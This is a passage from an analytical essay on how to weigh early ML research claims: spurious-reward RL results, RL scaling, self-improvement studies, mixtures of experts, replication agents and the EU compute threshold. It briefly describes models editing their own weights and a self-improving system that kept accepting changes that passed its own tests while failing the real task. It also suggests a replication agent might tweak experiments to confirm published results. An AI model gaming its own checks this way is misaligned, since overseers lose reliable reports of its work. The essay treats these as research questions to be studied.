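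*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same project, reports that a prompt unrelated to the question improved this model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. If that means percentage points, as it does in the paper, changing the prompt without any training raised the score nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

### Competing explanations

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code in its answers, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with false rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. This increase could explain only part of the improvement in the model's score. If the model had used code in every answer and stayed 60.9% accurate, its score would have risen by 11.5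 points, about half of the gain from random rewards.

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards could strengthen a habit because of clipping, a limit built into GRPO. Within one round of training, clipping stops the algorithm from rewarding changes that move a token's probability more than, say, 20% from its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Once its probability passes 0.6, the algorithm ignores rewards that would raise it further but still applies those that would lower it, so on average random rewards push it back down. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so it never gets that downward push. Random rewards can therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

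In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a simpler explanation, that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a test published after Qwen's release, it completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

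To remove the contamination, Wu and colleagues repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model. They concluded that the gains from false rewards come from contamination rather than Qwen's general skill in mathematics. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training with false rewards switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

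The memorisation on MATH-500 is hard to dispute, but the second experiment changed the task and the reward as well as the contamination. It used random arithmetic, and the team had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one because exact decimal answers were too hard to get right. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long calculations.

Memorised questions probably don't account for much of the gain from correct rewards on Minerva, a set of 272 harder science and mathematics questions. In their memory test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the truncated Minerva problems. Yet in the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the three models trained from it scored between 30.1% and 34.9%, compared with 17.3% for the starting model. Better formatting could account for some of that gain.

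Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both earlier explanations. They derive a limit on the size of the clipping effect and argue that the effect is too small to guide learning. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and on QwQ, another Alibaba model. They propose instead that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards go to wrong answers less often. They note that Oertell and colleagues independently found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

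A newer experiment makes it hard to accept any of these as a complete explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2, whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. They took one copy from the end of the main pretraining phase and another after a further 5 billion tokens of "mid-training" on selected, more task-focused data. They then trained both on the same stored answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems, with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the average gain was 0.6 points for the earlier copy and 4.5 for the later one. When the later copy had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7.

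Contamination can't fully explain gains on newly generated problems. Nor can the accuracy of the answers explain the difference between the two copies, because both trained on the same answers. Mao and colleagues think the later copy had skills it could not yet use reliably, and that even a random push sometimes brought them out. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. One OLMo-2 copy's score still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without it.

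The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it is. With the earlier copy's answers, the later copy's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Each average covers 16 runs, so that run contributed about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain, and the other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 points. With the later copy's own answers, the gains were spread across more runs.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. Developers can act on the practical finding in the meantime. Before crediting a gain to a new reward, they should train the same model with a random reward, try the new reward on a second model family, and test on questions newer than the training data.

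### Whether the training adds new abilities

Correct rewards clearly raise scores, but they might do so only by making the model more likely to produce correct solutions it could already find. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after training on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts, often hundreds, the original models caught up and usually overtook them.

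A hypothetical test with two questions shows how this can happen. Before training, the model solves the easier question 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easier question 90% of the time but no longer uses the approach that sometimes worked on the harder one.

| Attempts at each question | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
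| 5 | 46% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who needs one good answer, but it can solve fewer of the questions than it could before training. On this view, reinforcement learning shifts probability from rarer solutions to familiar ones.

But with enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. A model guessing at random among 100 numbers has a 92% chance of picking the right one at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the written reasoning to check for this, and included programming tasks, where lucky guesses are much less likely. The possibility of lucky guesses weakens the evidence from short-answer tests but does not invalidate it.

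NVIDIA researchers replied that most experiments had stopped too early. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, on about 136,000 problems that included programming, science and logic puzzles as well as mathematics. On some tasks, the trained model did well where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. Training expanded the range of problems the model could solve most where the original was weakest, and often expanded it little or not at all in mathematics, where the original was already strong. Both findings can therefore be right about different tasks.

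Smaller studies are also mixed. On their random arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen trained with correct rewards did better in one attempt than the original did in its best of 16, but Llama did not. Sixteen attempts are a weak test of what the original can solve, since a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 16 about 72% of the time. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR led its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. This suggests that on this test the training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, though Hochlehnert and colleagues rightly say that it is not a consistent collapse in the variety of its outputs.

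Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model directly on the MATH benchmark's test problems gave no advantage when they used reinforcement learning. The model scored 74.00% on the test after training on the test problems and 74.04% after training on the official training problems. With supervised fine-tuning on plain question-and-answer pairs, the corresponding scores were 64.2% and 23.6%. The team concludes that such benchmarks can no longer separate good reinforcement-learning methods from better ones.

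The same figures also fit the view that reinforcement learning mainly improves the use of existing skills. A right-or-wrong reward gives the model very little information about an answer it has not already produced, so a model is unlikely to memorise a test through this kind of training. This complicates the claim by Hochlehnert and colleagues that these methods easily overfit, since a lower score on a newer test can have other causes.

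### Whether the gains continue with more computation

Even a method that adds new abilities may run out of room. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve as the computation C increases:

R = R₀ + (L − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

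R₀ is the starting score, L is the ceiling the curve approaches, M is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The ScaleRL recipe followed its predicted curve in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

The ceiling matters because a recipe that improves quickly may have a low ceiling. Suppose two recipes start at 20% with B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling after 3,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway after 10,000.

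| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 35% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 40% |
| 18,000 | 46% | 46% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 56% |

Anyone relying on a small trial would pick the wrong recipe. In the ScaleRL experiments, recipes differed in their performance ceilings, but many of the details that researchers debate, including how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. This may help explain why the gains reported for so many variants did not last, since a recipe that only learns faster looks like a more capable one if every training run stops early.

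Any curve like this has to level off, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, so the levelling-off alone is not evidence that the family has reached a limit. The ceiling is also specific to one starting model and one set of training conditions. Khatri and colleagues found higher ceilings with a larger model and with more room for written reasoning.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks cost will become a limit sooner. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared the slopes of OpenAI's charts for o1. By his estimate, increasing the computation for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold gave about the same improvement as increasing that for answering 100-fold. Developers could afford such increases for early reasoning models because the reinforcement learning had cost so little to begin with. If it starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, two tenfold increases raise the total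 training bill from 1.01 to 2 times the cost of pretraining, and a third raises it to 11 times.

That argument depends on a few charts that don't label the amounts of computation, and later recipes may be more efficient. It also leaves out some of the benefit, since a model trained to reason can make better use of extra thinking time. But the arithmetic of tenfold increases applies to any method whose gains grow this slowly, and it is a good reason not to assume that the rapid progress of late 2024 will continue at the same rate.

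Leading models kept improving in 2026, though their results don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the other work it credits.

### What a break in the trend can show

If reasoning models changed the pace of progress, the change might show up in a combined index of many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. That speedup began five months before o1-preview was released, but o1-preview itself raised the record from 130.0 to 135.9, nearly five months of progress at the new rate and about nine at the old one.

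The earlier date does not rule out reasoning models as the cause. Suppose the record grew by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points, and then grew by 15 points a year. An analyst who fits two straight lines that have to meet will place the bend too early, because the later line, extended backwards, crosses the earlier one 3/7 of a year before the jump, in April 2024. If the jump were 6 points, the lines would cross about ten months before it.

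The same data also fit other explanations, and the timing of a bend cannot separate them. Developers were spending more on pretraining, improving their data and giving models more computation for answering. Many of the index's benchmarks are in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easiest, so a faster rise there might overstate progress on other work.

Developers released their first reasoning models at different times, but a jump in scores at each release would be hard to attribute to reinforcement learning alone, because developers often changed the underlying model and the amount of thinking time as well. A comparison within one model is better evidence. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%, starting from the same pretrained network. That result covers one training run and one test, so it is little help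 in estimating how much of the industry's overall progress came from the method.

### Where the method stands in late 2026

DeepSeek, which did the most to make the recipe public, has since changed part of it. For its previous generation of models, it used a stage of mixed reinforcement learning to train one model on many kinds of task together. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek has "entirely replaced" that stage with on-policy distillation. But the company still uses GRPO in the step before distillation.

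DeepSeek first trains specialist models, each in its own field, with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, using GRPO settings close to those it used before. It also trains separate specialists for different amounts of thinking, with different length limits. The final model then learns from all the specialists. It writes its own answers, and at each token, training moves its probabilities for every possible next token towards those the specialists would have given.

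Distillation gives the final model far more information than a reward would. For a 1,000-token answer, a right-or-wrong check returns a single number, while a specialist returns a full set of probabilities over a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for each token in the answer. But DeepSeek still uses reinforcement learning to train the specialists. Anyone who counted adoption by looking only at the last stage of training would wrongly conclude that V4 had dropped reinforcement learning.

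The rewards have changed more than the algorithm. Rules and test cases still work for mathematics and much programming. For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek has the model judge answers against a written list of criteria, and also uses reinforcement learning to improve its judging. These rewards are no longer verifiable in the original sense, and a model that judges its own kind of work may miss the kinds of errors it makes. The evidence from mathematics and code therefore doesn't automatically apply to these tasks.

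## How early a verdict can be given

Researchers still disagree about why reinforcement learning improves reasoning, but large developers adopted it within months. People who favour acting on early signs conclude that a company should not wait until researchers agree on why a method works. They add that a replication may never come, since outsiders have little reason to spend money repeating someone else's experiment, and that adoption becomes visible only after the adopters have gained their advantage.

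Others prefer to wait for replication and adoption because most new methods disappoint. Someone who had adopted every optimizer announced since 2020 would have switched many times for little or no gain. Part of the disagreement is about the harm of acting too early or waiting too long, which varies from person to person. The rest is about how much a single early result should change anyone's mind, which can be estimated.

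### How the evidence adds up

Suppose that 10% of proposed methods work, and that a test comes out positive for 80% of the methods that work (the test's power) and 5% of those that don't (the false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 proposed methods, 100 work, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 900 that don't work, 45 test positive. A method with one positive result therefore has an 80 in 125 chance of working, or 64%.

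If the inventors tried ten versions and reported only the best, a useless method has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ chance, or about 40%, of passing at least once. So 361 of the 900 useless methods pass, along with nearly all of the 100 good ones, and the chance that a reported success is real falls to 100 in 461, or 22%. If an independent group then tests each reported success once, about 80 good methods and 18 useless ones pass, which raises the chance to 82%.

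| Evidence so far | Chance that the method works |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One clean positive result | 64% |
| Best of ten versions | 22% |
| Best of ten, then a successful independent replication | 82% |
| Best of ten, then a successful replication that often repeats the original's faults | 30% |
| Best of ten, then a failed independent replication | 6% |

The fifth row assumes that a replication of a false result has a 50% chance of repeating the fault that produced it, because it uses the same code, data or base model. This is plausible, since two groups that tested a new reward on Qwen2.5-Math could have confirmed each other's gains even if the reward was assigned at random.

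The 64% figure depends heavily on the starting figure of 10%. If only 1% of methods work, one clean result gives a 14% chance that the method works, and if 30% work, it gives 87%. Nobody knows the true share, but 10% is plausible for changes to the Transformer. In the 2021 comparison by Narang and colleagues, six of 51 variants improved the loss without adding parameters or slowing the model down.

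The false-positive rate matters about as much. Raising it from 5% to 20% lowers the 64% to 31%, while lowering the power from 80% to 50% lowers the 64% only to 53%. The usual 5% accounts only for chance, not for leaked test questions or badly tuned baselines.

Power matters more when a replication fails. After one clean success, a failed test with 80% power lowers the chance that the method works from 64% to 27%. If the failed test had only 50% power, the chance would still be 48%, so a failure in a small, noisy test isn't enough reason to abandon a method.

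### A model that edits its own weights

The formula is harder to apply to a new claim, because that first requires deciding what the claim is. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics practice problems. The model could write and run code, and could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The software blocked gradients and optimizers, so every change to the weights came from a short program the model wrote.

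The main results come from eight sessions in which the researchers' software also checked each edit once on reserved problems. The model then chose to submit its edit in three sessions and to withdraw it in five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems, each answered eight times. Another edit gained 4.0 points. Both gains have p-values below 0.00001, so chance in the test is not a plausible explanation, even after correcting for the eight sessions.

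The edit was less impressive than "a model improved itself" suggests. It added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. This setting helps control how fast the layer's memory of earlier text fades. Afterwards, fewer answers hit the limit of 16,384 tokens. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. The edit seems to have made the model better at finishing its answers, but there is no sign that it learned any mathematics.

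Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so a newly submitted edit replaced the last one rather than building on it. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the sessions, but three unrelated edits submitted in random order would have a one in six chance of arriving in order of increasing accuracy.

The claim that this ability "emerges with scale" also needs more evidence. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion one damaged itself and withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The largest model did behave differently. It measured its internal activity and revised its edits after failed tests, whereas the two middle models mostly added random noise to their weights. But each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and the largest model also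 withdrew its edit at the token limit that all four sizes shared. Its successful sessions had a lower limit, which made tests faster.

In a second task, the researchers took a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have raised it to 55.0%. The fault was also easy to spot, because the largest value in that matrix was 1,397 times the typical one, and this ratio did not exceed 162 in any other matrix the model checked.

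The most useful next test would compare the model with a simple script that is given the same 20 runs and tries raising and lowering a few groups of settings. If the script found an equally good edit, the gain would be real but the model's reasoning would deserve little credit for it. The result also needs to be tested on a second model family, because the tendency to loop may be peculiar to this one. As of 26 November, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, had found no independent replication. The preprint had appeared only ten days earlier, so the lack of replication is very weak evidence against the result.

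### The MIT experiment that came first

Two weeks earlier, on 2 November, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT had published a blog post about a stronger model editing a weaker one. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* that GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, about 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Before the edit, 93% of the answers hit the 32,768-token limit, and afterwards 33.1% did. The share of answers that finished therefore rose from about 7% to 67%, which is more than enough to account for the higher score. Astra had found and weakened a pattern in two layers that kept the model repeating itself. The team then tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. This control makes the post more convincing because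 it shows where the method stops working. Editing can remove an obstacle to skills a model already has, but nobody has shown that it can add new ones.

The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business site Инк. One good session can't establish how often others succeed, which matters as much as the best score. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that the team released its logs, code and edited networks, so outsiders are well placed to check.

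The Illinois-led work by Fan and colleagues is the closest thing to a follow-up. It supports the general idea that a language model can find and fix a looping fault by editing weights. But it should count as less than an independent replication, because both teams worked on Qwen3.5 models with the same kind of fault. Fan's team also supplied a ready-made function for the kind of edit Astra had made, which weakens a chosen direction in a matrix. The best edit in Fan's study was of a different kind, which counts in the study's favour.

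### Pretraining without real-world data

A third claim is more ambitious and further from practical use. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models without text, images or other material from the world. The preprint dates from September, and Tel Aviv University publicized it later. Two networks start with random parameters. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and the learner tries to predict their output one byte at a time.

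The difficult part is deciding which programs to reward. The team compares two directions of change in the learner's parameters: the change that a new sequence would cause, and the change that has accumulated since about the midpoint of training so far. The generator gets a high reward when the two line up. A sequence the learner has mastered causes almost no change, and noise causes changes in unrelated directions, so both get low rewards. Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would teach it to produce random noise, which is as hard to predict as possible but teaches the learner nothing.

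The learner's predictions of real text, images, music and speech improved steadily as the team used more computation. The same learner improved much more slowly when trained on randomly chosen programs, so the generator's choices helped. The generator had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average.

The results so far come only from models with fewer than 25 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 has about 64,000 times as many. The team chose the reward after trying several at small scale, so it may have done well partly by luck. The team also used real web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, though never to train the models. This small leak makes the results on images and music cleaner evidence than those on text. On text and code, a simpler method did better, which was to train a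 model on sentences from artificial grammars designed by hand. Developers of language models therefore have no reason to switch yet.

The university's account, republished by Science X as *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, mentions a further experiment in which this training helped a model learn faster from real data afterwards. If that holds at larger sizes, it will matter more than the headline result, because a useful language model still has to learn facts about the world. In the same account, Yoav Levine, who supervised the work, says that the team "disproved" the assumption that useful learning needs real-world data, but he also calls the study "a proof of concept involving small models". "Proof of concept" is the better description, and "disproved" also gives too little credit to earlier work. Cowsik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peter Bloem, which had already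 found that predictions of real data improved after training on the output of random computations. Bloem's study supports the general idea but doesn't test the new reward.

### What studies of self-improvement usually leave out

Two of these three claims concern AI systems that improve AI systems, and such claims have a common weakness. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 114 studies from an October 2026 search of the preprint site arXiv. Ninety described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements help it make further improvements. The audit separates product claims (the final system is better) from process claims (the procedure works repeatedly, or has itself become better).

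About 60% of the 90 studies tested the final system on tasks that were not used to choose it. Only 22% ran the whole procedure at least twice and tested the results, so for most of the others nobody can tell whether the procedure is reliable or succeeded by luck in one run. In a sample that people coded by hand, the figures were lower, at 45% and 14%.

To show that an improver has itself improved, researchers need what the audit calls a swap test. They give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare the results. Otherwise, the later improver may look better only because it started from a better system. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test.

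By these standards, Fan and colleagues did better than most. They tested on new problems and reported eight sessions, all from the same starting point. Two of the eight produced a clear gain. If each session has a fixed chance of success, that result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%, so the procedure can work but its reliability is unknown. They did not test recursion, because the original model did the editing every time and no edited model tried to improve itself again. A straightforward swap test would have the original model and the best edited version each edit the original weights several times, and then compare the results.

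The audit describes a robotics study in which the system kept accepting changes that passed its own tests but never succeeded at the target task. An early rise in scores inside an improvement loop is therefore weaker evidence than the same rise on tasks the loop has never used.

### The opposite error: mixtures of experts

Anyone who waited for adoption before judging mixtures of experts would have been wrong about them for years. In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward step. A mixture of experts has many versions of that step, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only one or a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without doing much more arithmetic per token.

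The idea of a mixture of experts dates from the early 1990s. In January 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google applied it to language at large scale, in models with up to 137 billion parameters. They reported better language modelling and translation for the same or less computation. Few developers outside Google followed. The method became widely used only after December 2023, when the French company Mistral released Mixtral, an open model with about 47 billion parameters that uses about 13 billion for each token. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 are also mixtures of experts.

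Bad timing caused part of the delay. Shazeer's team had put its experts between LSTM layers, and the Transformer replaced LSTMs within a few years, so researchers had to rebuild the method for a new design. Engineering problems also slowed adoption. A router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others untrained. The experts are on different chips, so the chips must exchange a lot of data at every layer. When Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer presented a simpler version called the Switch Transformer in 2021, they blamed slow adoption on complexity, communication overhead and unstable training.

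A comparison at equal parameter counts is the test most likely to misjudge mixture-of-experts models, because it gives an ordinary 47-billion-parameter model about 3.6 times as much computation per token as Mixtral. The ordinary model should win, and a careful team would conclude that the experts don't help. The benefit appears when both models use the same amount of computation. Narang and colleagues found that the Switch Transformer had a lower loss than the ordinary design but many more parameters. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on what is scarce. Someone running a model on one graphics card may care mainly about memory, while a developer serving millions of people cares more about computation.

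As late as 2024, adoption was a misleading guide to whether mixtures of experts would last. Meta chose a standard dense design for its largest Llama 3 model that July, citing training stability, then switched to mixtures of experts for Llama 4 the following April. Its earlier rejection was deliberate but concerned the engineering at the time, and an observer in 2024 could have mistaken it for a lasting judgment on the method.

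A good early test would have compared both designs at several sizes, with equal computation, and separately measured how fast each ran on real machines. The verdict in 2017 would probably have been that the method worked but was not yet practical for most developers. People would then have known to watch for progress on the communication and stability problems. Once someone solves those problems, the earlier lack of adoption is no longer evidence against the method.

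### Whether AI agents will make replication cheap

Most of the November claims would be easier to judge if replication took days and cost little. AI agents can already do some of the work. In April 2025 The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* described PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best initial score was 21%. Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

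OpenAI made those measurements itself, and the average combines very different success rates. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. A replication needs both, and a mistake at launch can ruin the comparison without anyone noticing.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) presents Faraday, an agent that the London company Inherent trained to replicate research. The training and test set has 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, Faraday reads a paper with one results figure removed and has to rebuild the experiment behind that figure, leaving the programming to an OpenAI coding agent. Инк reports the company's claim that Faraday beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on this test, which the company designed.

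Faraday's training rewards it partly for matching the original paper's conclusions. That makes sense when the paper is right, but replications are most valuable when the paper is wrong. An agent that has learned to expect agreement may keep adjusting an experiment until it gets the published result. If such an agent confirmed 80% of true results and 30% of false ones, its confirmation would raise the chance that a best-of-ten result is real from 22% to 42%, whereas an independent replication with a 5% false-positive rate would raise it to 82%. Developers should therefore test these agents on papers with known errors and report how often they confirm a false claim.

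Some tests that sound like replication measure rediscovery, which is harder. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives agents the data, baselines and evaluation code from five published papers but withholds the new method, so the agents have to invent something that beats the baseline. An agent's failure at this isn't evidence about whether the original method works. In a test that Epoch AI reportedly ran in October 2026, agents trying to match a recently published training method got at most about 35% of its gain. That is a poor replication result if the agents had the paper, but a partial success at rediscovery if they had only the goal.

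Agents have done worse when they had to exercise judgment. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-based team describes giving agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World. The agents had handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after weak tests on poor or artificial data. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and some members of the team have publicly doubted that recursive self-improvement is close, so the scores may be a little harsh. But Prime Intellect saw a related problem in its training contest, where models differed greatly in how carefully they ran experiments and interpreted noisy results.

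An agent replicating a paper needs less judgment than it would for open-ended research, because the paper already supplies the idea and the experimental design. It still has to decide whether a failure comes from the method or from its own code, which human teams also find difficult.

Agents also can't remove the cost of computation. At the speed of the machines in the Tencent study, one run of DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter test of hyper-connections would take a few thousand chip-hours, which a well-funded group can afford. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V4's would take several million chip-hours. Cheap agents could therefore make replication routine for small and medium-sized models within a few years, but checking claims about the largest models would still depend on the companies that train them.

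### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

Someone who has to act needs to know how much evidence is enough, and the answer depends on what they stand to lose. Let L be the loss from using a method that turns out not to work, and G the gain from using one that does. If p is the chance that it works, using it pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

p > L / (L + G).

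A researcher might lose one week on a bad idea and save ten weeks with a good one. Trying an idea is then worthwhile if its chance of being good is above 1/11, or about 9%. Under the earlier assumptions, a typical new method has a better chance than that before anyone has tested it, so researchers can sensibly try methods they would not yet recommend.

Suppose a developer is planning a $100 million training run, and a new method would save 10% of the cost, or $10 million, if it worked but waste $50 million if it failed halfway through. Using the method saves money on average only if its chance of working is above 50/60, or about 83%. A best-of-ten result with one successful independent replication has an 82% chance, just below that threshold.

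The developer can also pay for more evidence before deciding whether to use the method or wait. Suppose a $1 million pilot has the same 80% power and 5% false-positive rate as before. A success would raise the chance to about 99%, and a failure would lower it to about 48%. On these numbers, running the pilot and following its result is worth about $5 million on average after subtracting the pilot's cost. The real value could be much lower, because a small pilot may miss a fault that appears only in a large model, as happened with HybridNorm.

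Regulators have a harder problem, because a rule can outlast the method it was based on. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models have extra duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. When legislators agreed on that number in late 2023, most of the progress in language models had come from larger training runs, so training computation was a reasonable stand-in for capability. Developers could also estimate it before releasing a model.

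OpenAI released o1-preview a month after the Act entered into force. From then on, developers could also improve results by using more computation on each question. In ARC Prize's test of the o3 preview, making about 170 times as many attempts at each puzzle raised the same model's score by 12 points, but the computation used for training, which the threshold counts, was identical.

Reinforcement learning before release counts toward the Act's total, which includes computation used to improve a model after pretraining. This can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek-V4's pretraining fell only about 3% short, so a little further training would take it past. The estimate is too rough to establish whether the model is above or below the threshold. Computation that customers pay for after release does not count, however much it adds to what the model can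 do.

The EU had reason to act before training methods settled, since they may never settle and having no rule has drawbacks too. The Act also limits the damage from a wrong guess, because the European Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as benchmark performance or number of users. An adjustable threshold makes L smaller, so a regulator can justify adopting it on weaker evidence than a permanent one would need. But this only works if someone keeps checking whether training computation still predicts what models can do, and changes the threshold when it doesn't.
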